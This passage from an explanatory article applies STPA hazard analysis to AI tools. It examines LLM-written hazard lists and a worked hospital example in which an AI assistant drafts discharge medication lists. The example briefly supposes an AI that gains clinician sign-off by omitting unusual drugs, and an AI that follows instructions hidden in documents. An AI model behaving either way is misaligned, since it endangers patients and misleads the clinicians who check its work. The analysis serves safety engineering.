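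The expert and the model both put what STPA would call a cause (a malfunction) and a loss (a collision) into one "hazardous event". The benchmark doesn't penalise this. It also supplies the same failure mode and vehicle-level hazard in every case, so it can't show whether a model would distinguish a failure mode from a hazard.

Two engineers checked each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a third resolved the rest. That level of agreement is encouraging, but the engineers were reviewing finished entries, and people writing entries from scratch can disagree in many more ways.

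### A pipeline with eight checks

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that also writes the hazards. A language model reads a description of a system and writes the losses, then the hazards, then a model of who controls what. Ordinary code creates a blank entry for every way each control action could be unsafe, and the language model fills in each entry or explains why it doesn't apply. The language model then writes a safety constraint for each unsafe control action.

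The tool then runs eight automatic checks. The paper's two descriptions of them differ slightly, but together they cover vague or overconfident wording, passive voice, unverified standards, missing confidence levels, missing limitations and missing links. The tool won't produce a PDF until the errors are gone or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

Neither description includes a check for causes mislabeled as hazards. "Brake failure", with a link to "death or injury" and a stated confidence level, would probably pass. The unsafe control actions and constraints could then all link back to it, and the analysis would look complete.

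The tool can also compare the output of several models. Tetteh and colleagues measured the agreement between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini when both analysed the tool itself, averaged over five runs with different instructions:

| Kind of entry | Agreement by shared words | Agreement by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22% | 75% |
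| Safety constraints | 16% | 58% |

Both columns use the same model output and differ only in how entries are matched. The shared-word method removes common words from two entries, then divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. It counts the entries as a match if the result is above 0.4. The other method uses a small language model to convert each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts two entries as a match if their lists are similar enough.

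An invented example shows how shared words can mislead:

- A: Aircraft does not slow down after landing
- B: Aircraft does not decelerate after touchdown
- C: Brakes do not slow aircraft after landing

A and B describe the same hazard, but after common words are removed, they share only one of five distinct words, "aircraft", so they score 0.2 and don't match. A and C share three of four words, so they score 0.75 and match, although C describes a component and is one cause of A. A comparison by meaning would probably match A with B, but it might well match both with C. Better matching therefore recognizes paraphrases but doesn't detect that C is mislabeled.

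List length also affects the agreement score, because the tool divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list. For an emergency braking system, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 13 losses and Llama 3.3 wrote seven. Claude used five entries for injuries, divided by victim, severity and cause, and Llama used one. Even if every Llama entry matched one of Claude's, the agreement would be only 54%.

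Tetteh and colleagues treat the figures based on meaning as an upper bound, so the two models agreed on between a fifth and about 70% of their hazards. That range is too wide to be much use. The models also come from the same company and could share the same mistakes. Tetteh and colleagues say the most important validation still missing is having safety engineers score the analyses.

One table in the paper shows nine hazards from the tool's analysis of itself, this time written by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four fit the STPA criteria well, including "an analysis that failed its checks is exported as if it had passed". Two look like causes: hidden instructions in the input that influence the analysis, and a voting component that miscounts findings because it compares only their words. The other three are borderline.

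The phrase "in a state where" makes the voting entry sound like a hazard, but the entry describes a failure mode, a component miscounting votes. Inverting the entry gives a requirement for better voting, but both models could overlook the same danger even if that requirement were met. The hazard is closer to "engineer relies on an analysis that omits a real danger". The entry also describes a weakness of the tool's shared-word matching.

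Two doubtful entries out of nine can't give an error rate, because Tetteh and colleagues chose the excerpt to illustrate other points. The loss lists have similar problems. For example, DeepSeek-V3 listed "unintended braking causing rear-end collisions" as a loss, which combines a hazard (the braking) with a loss (the collisions).

Written instructions might help. When Tetteh and colleagues added 21 principles for doing an analysis to the prompt, the average score on 20 deliberately difficult requests rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The requests tested for problems such as invented standards, skipped steps and overconfidence. None of the test categories covered confusing causes with hazards, but a team could add a principle about this and test it the same way.

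### How to measure mislabeling

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which covers medical devices, argues that evaluating model-written analyses requires expert reference analyses and safety-specific metrics. The share of entries mislabeled as hazards could be one such metric and would not be difficult to measure.

Participants would read a description of an AI product for which nobody has published a hazard analysis, so that language models couldn't have memorised the answer. The description would specify the losses and the system boundary, so that everyone analysed the same system. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would just list the hazards. The other half would first read the STPA definition of a hazard and learn to invert each entry into a requirement. Language models would do the task several times with each set of instructions.

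Two safety engineers would then label each entry as a hazard, cause, failure mode, loss or something else, without knowing who wrote it or what instructions the writer had. Their raw agreement could be misleading. If each engineer calls 80% of the entries hazards, they will agree on whether an entry is a hazard 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If they agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance.

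The main result would be the share of entries that aren't hazards. The researchers would also have to count how many hazards on an expert list each participant missed, because someone who lists only one hazard, correctly, would have no mislabeled entries.

Suppose the instructions reduce mislabeling from 40% of entries to 20%. If every entry were independent, about 80 entries per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But someone who mislabels one entry will probably mislabel others. With eight entries per person and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between them, each group would need about 250 entries, or 31 people. At a minute per entry, each engineer could label all of the roughly 500 entries from both groups in a little over eight hours.

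## A mixed AI risk register rewritten

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads its records, drafts the list of medicines each patient should take after going home, and queues the matching prescriptions. A clinician then checks and signs both. This example is invented, but similar tools exist. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes one that drafts a summary from the patient's electronic record for a clinician to edit and sign. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London was piloting another in February, according to *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026).

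The hospital and the vendor are the designers, so the system boundary includes the model, the vendor's software, the hospital's records and the staff. Patients, family doctors and high-street pharmacies are in the environment. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* (Hermann, Amann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding which drug a patient needs from the technical job of passing on its name, dose and frequency. The assistant does only the technical job, so a doctor's bad choice of drug belongs in a different analysis.

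The hospital's risk register has eleven entries: hallucination, prompt injection, biased training data, data drift, clinician over-trust, misaligned model, model outage, unsafe output, privacy breach, patient death and regulatory fine.

### Four questions

The team can type each entry by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

1. Is it the harm itself? Then it is a loss.
2. Is it outside our control? Then it belongs to the environment.
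3. Does it name a component or a reason? Then it is a cause, which includes failure modes and attacks.
4. Is it a state we never want? Then it is a hazard.

The order of the questions matters. A team that started with the last one would mislabel "patient death" as a hazard, because nobody wants a patient to die. If the answer to all four questions is no, the entry probably describes ordinary operation, such as "assistant reads patient records", and can come off the list.

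| Entry | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Cause (failure mode) | The model makes a particular kind of mistake |
| Prompt injection | Cause (attack) | Somebody plants instructions in a text the assistant reads |
| Biased training data | Cause | It explains why the model might be wrong |
| Data drift | Environment or cause | It depends on what has changed |
| Clinician over-trust | Cause | It explains why a check might fail |
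| Misaligned model | Cause | It names a component and a reason |
| Model outage | Cause (failure mode) | A component stops working |
| Unsafe output | Unfinished hazard | Nobody has specified what "unsafe" means |
| Privacy breach | Loss or hazard | It depends on whether anyone has seen the data |
| Patient death | Loss | It is the harm itself |
| Regulatory fine | Loss | It costs the hospital or vendor money |

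None of the eleven is a hazard the team could use as it stands.

"Unsafe output" gets a yes to the fourth question only because nobody wants anything unsafe. The team has to ask whoever wrote the entry what the output would look like. If the answer is "a list with the wrong drugs on it", the team can rewrite the entry as a hazard. "Privacy breach" needs two entries, one for a stranger being able to read a patient's data and one for the stranger having read it.

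The hospital can't stop people from hiding instructions in documents such as referral letters. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) lists intentional misuse among the things that are typically beyond designers' control. But the designers can influence how the assistant responds to hidden instructions, so a better entry is the cause "assistant follows instructions hidden in a document".

"Data drift" also combines changes the designers control with changes they don't. A new drug is a change in the environment, while new record software is the hospital's own decision. The cause "Nobody retests the assistant after drugs, patients or records change" covers both, and the designers can work on it.

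"Misaligned model" is a cause, but it is too vague to investigate. One specific version is that the vendor trained the model to write lists that clinicians sign without changes, and the model learned to leave out unusual drugs because clinicians tend to question them.

The fine counts as a loss if the hospital and vendor decide to treat it as one. Most fines would follow an injury or a leak, but a regulator could fine the hospital for missing paperwork even when no patient was in danger. The team leaves that case to the hospital's lawyers and records the decision, because Leveson and Thomas advise documenting any losses an analysis excludes.

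### From losses to constraints

The team agrees on four losses:

- L-1: a patient dies or is injured
- L-2: a patient's private information reaches somebody with no right to it
- L-3: the hospital or vendor pays a fine, other than for paperwork alone
- L-4: the hospital loses bed space that other patients need

In the hazards, "verified record" means the drugs and doses that a doctor or pharmacist has confirmed for the patient, including changes made during the stay. These entries may be scattered across several computer systems, which is one reason the hospital wants help with the list.

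| No. | Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | A medication list that differs from the patient's verified record is waiting for signature | L-1, L-3 | Every list waiting for signature must match the verified record at that moment |
| H-2 | The verified record doesn't match the treatment the doctors chose | L-1, L-3 | The verified record must match the treatment the doctors chose |
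| H-3 | A pharmacy can dispense a prescription that no clinician has approved in its current form | L-1, L-3 | Pharmacies must be able to dispense only the version a clinician approved |
| H-4 | Somebody without permission can read a patient's data | L-2, L-3 | Only people with permission must be able to read a patient's data |
| H-5 | A patient has been ready to leave for two hours without an approved medication list | L-1, L-4 | Every patient must have an approved list within two hours of being ready to leave |

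H-1 exists before anybody signs, even though the clinician can still correct the list at that point. Berger explains that STPA is a worst-case method and sets existing safeguards aside, since they may not work when people need them. The clinician's signature is one of those safeguards. H-1 therefore gets a second constraint: "If a list differs from the verified record, the clinician must learn which line differs before signing."

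The words "which line" matter because a general warning wouldn't help anyone find the mistake. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives a sample constraint under which a machine-learning product must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does. A hospital could arguably meet that constraint by printing "AI can make mistakes" on every list.

A constraint can also be vaguer than its hazard. In Berger's worked example, the hazard is that a driverless industrial vehicle "moves when there are people nearby". The matching constraint is that its movement must not cause a safety risk to people nearby, so an engineer has to work out again what counts as a risk. Berger's more detailed constraints fix this, for example by requiring the vehicle to stop when people are on the crosswalk.

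### Causes under each hazard

The team can now put the old causes under the hazards they contribute to, and then ask what else could lead to each hazard.

| Hazard | Causes from the old register | Causes it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: list differs from record | Hallucination, prompt injection, biased training data, data drift, misaligned model | Assistant omits a drug; assistant misreads an abbreviation; record changes after the assistant writes the list |
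| H-2: record is wrong | Clinician over-trust | Incomplete history at admission; misheard drug name; computer systems that don't exchange data |
| H-3: unapproved prescription | Prompt injection, misaligned model | Software allows changes after signature; staff share a login |
| H-4: data open to strangers | Prompt injection | Staff file a list under the wrong patient; vendor keeps data it no longer needs |
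| H-5: no approved list | Model outage | Ward has no procedure for writing lists by hand; no clinician is free to sign |

Clinician over-trust was the hardest entry to place. It weakens the check that should catch a wrong draft, but it can't make the draft wrong, because the draft exists before the clinician sees it. It is also a cause of H-2, because a signed list becomes part of the patient's record.

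Training may not be enough to remedy over-trust. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial doesn't show how much the training helped.

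The design of the signing screen may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. "Correcting a line takes longer than signing" is a more useful entry than "clinician over-trust" because the designers can change the screen.

One path from a cause to a loss through H-1 involves methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients usually take once a week and that can kill them if they take it every day.

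| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| The verified record says "methotrexate 10 mg OW", and the assistant expands "OW" (once weekly) as "once daily" | Cause (failure mode) |
| A list with daily methotrexate is waiting for signature | Hazard (H-1) |
| The clinician signs it without noticing | Failed safeguard |
| A high-street pharmacy dispenses the drug, and the patient takes it every day | Environment |
| The patient dies | Loss (L-1) |

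Clinicians seem to miss this kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department, where a language model drafted 58 of the discharge documents. Before signing, the clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Abbreviations therefore made up 16 of the 20 errors that remained after review, and a hospital that tracked only invented content would miss most of them.

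The trial was small, and the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as having serious consequences. Checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed speech-recognition notes.

### What the old register missed

Omission is probably the most important cause missing from the register. Hermann and colleagues compared discharge letters at a German hospital with patients' medication records from their last day there. The letters for 60 of 176 patients had at least one unintended discrepancy, and 83 of the 104 discrepancies were missing drugs. Missing drugs are easy to overlook because, as *For the record* points out, the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

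The word "hallucination" doesn't always cover omissions. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination, but *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses the word only for added information and treats omission as a separate error. A tester who read the register with the narrower definition in mind would look for drugs that shouldn't be on the list and might never check for missing ones.

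Even invented content can be hard to recognise. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a model summarised telephone calls about heart attack patients. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, but the summary stated that the patient had received it. The drug had been mentioned in the call, so a reviewer who only looked for unfamiliar names would have missed the error.

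The old register also had no entry for a wrong record. In the German study, at least half of the discrepancies in discharge letters arose at admission, when staff recorded what the patient was already taking. *REAMINAS* (vom Hofe, Günther and colleagues, 2026) describes these admission records as often inadequate, particularly in emergency departments. Transfers also introduced errors. Hermann and colleagues found 45 discrepancies in 72 transfers to or from intensive care, where the software couldn't exchange data with the other wards' system, but only four in 92 transfers between general wards.

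AI can make the record wrong as well. Healthwatch England found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). If the assistant copied such a record perfectly, the list would match it and H-1 would not occur, but the patient could still get the wrong drug. H-2 therefore needs its own entry and controls. One possible control is to have pharmacists take the medication history. In the German study, this was associated with 87% lower odds of a discrepancy at admission, but only some wards had pharmacists doing it, so other differences between wards may explain part of the gap.

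Six of the eleven old entries, the five causes in the table and "unsafe output", concern H-1. In the old register, each might have had its own owner and remedy. One control could address much of the danger from all six. Before a clinician sees the list, ordinary software could compare its drugs, doses and frequencies with the verified record and highlight every difference. It would highlight the daily methotrexate whether the error came from a misread abbreviation, biased data or a hidden instruction.

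H-1 can also occur when nothing has failed. Suppose the assistant writes a correct list at 10:00. At 11:30 a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are working poorly, and a doctor halves the dose of one drug in the record. At noon another clinician opens the list. The screen shows the list next to the copy of the record that the assistant used. The two match, and the clinician signs for the old dose.

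Everything met its specification, as on the Mars Polar Lander. The assistant used the record as it stood when somebody requested the list, the queue held the list until a clinician signed, the screen showed the assistant's source, and the clinician compared the list with that source. The comparison software would also miss this case if it used the 10:00 copy. The constraint for H-1 therefore includes "at that moment", which means checking the list against the current record when the clinician opens it and again when they sign it.

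None of the five hazards has to be caused by AI, so the hospital can also count them in lists that people write by hand. This matters because the old process may be worse. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports results for the Imperial tool from 1,294 past hospital stays. Reviewers gave 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 26.2% of the AI drafts. The study didn't use the tool on live wards, but it is a good reason to compare the assistant with how doctors actually perform rather than with perfection.

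### The vendor's own list

Now suppose the vendor writes a hazard list for its product alone. Its boundary includes the model and its software, but not the hospital's staff, records or signing screen. Several entries change type:

| Entry | Hospital and vendor together | Vendor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician over-trust | Cause | Environment |
| Verified record is wrong (H-2) | Hazard | Environment |
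| Hospital changes its abbreviations (one kind of data drift) | Cause | Environment |
| Assistant sends a list that differs from the records it received | Cause of H-1 | Hazard |
| Assistant sends no list | Cause of H-5 | Hazard |

Hallucination and biased training data are still causes, and a patient's death is still a loss. A model outage is also a cause, because the vendor could switch to a backup model and send the list anyway. If the vendor sold only the model, the outage would be the hazard.

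The words "it received" have the same effect as "as advised to ETCS" in the train control example. If the hospital sends an outdated record and the assistant copies it correctly, the vendor's hazard has not occurred. This division of work is reasonable as long as the hospital knows it has to deal with outdated records.

The division can also leave a danger with people who can't do much about it. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of their notes, while vendors control the design, model updates and data handling. A vendor that files over-trust under "environment" and does nothing more leaves clinicians to deal with it. The vendor would do better to attach conditions to the product, as railway suppliers do. For example, it could require the hospital's signing screen to highlight every difference from the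 current record, and promise to warn the hospital before updating the model.

### Likelihoods and missing hazards

The typed list doesn't show how likely any of the hazards is. The hospital would have to measure that, and the result may depend heavily on the method. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, using language models to review suspected errors. Changing only the reviewing model's instruction moved the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two different models with the same strict instruction flagged 27.8% and 54.8% of the notes.

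H-1 should be easier to count than errors in a whole clinical note, because the hospital can compare drugs, doses and frequencies directly. The hospital would still have to decide whether a brand name in place of a generic one counts as a difference.

An average error rate can mislead even when the errors are counted correctly. Leveson and Thomas point out that calculating the probability of a failure assumes that failures are random, and that software and people don't meet this assumption. If the assistant always misreads "OW", and two patients in every 1,000 have that abbreviation in their records, the error rate is 0.2%, but all of those patients get a wrong list. Leveson and Thomas also describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

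Without likelihoods, the team could rank the hazards by the losses they lead to, as Leveson and Thomas suggest. That doesn't help much here, because four of the five can lead to a patient's death. Berger adds a separate method, the Risk Priority Number, to find the most critical results of an analysis.

An analyst also can't prove from the list alone that it is complete. Both STPA guides warn that later steps may uncover new hazards. In one of those steps, the analyst asks whether each command in the system could be dangerous if it is given, not given, given too early, too late or in the wrong order, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

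Giving the command "queue a prescription" could be dangerous if the patient's family doctor has already issued a repeat prescription for the same drug under a brand name. The hospital's list is correct, a clinician has approved the new prescription, and the pharmacy can dispense both. The patient may then take a double dose, although none of the five hazards has occurred. The team should add a sixth hazard, "patient has two active prescriptions for the same drug", and go on to the next command.
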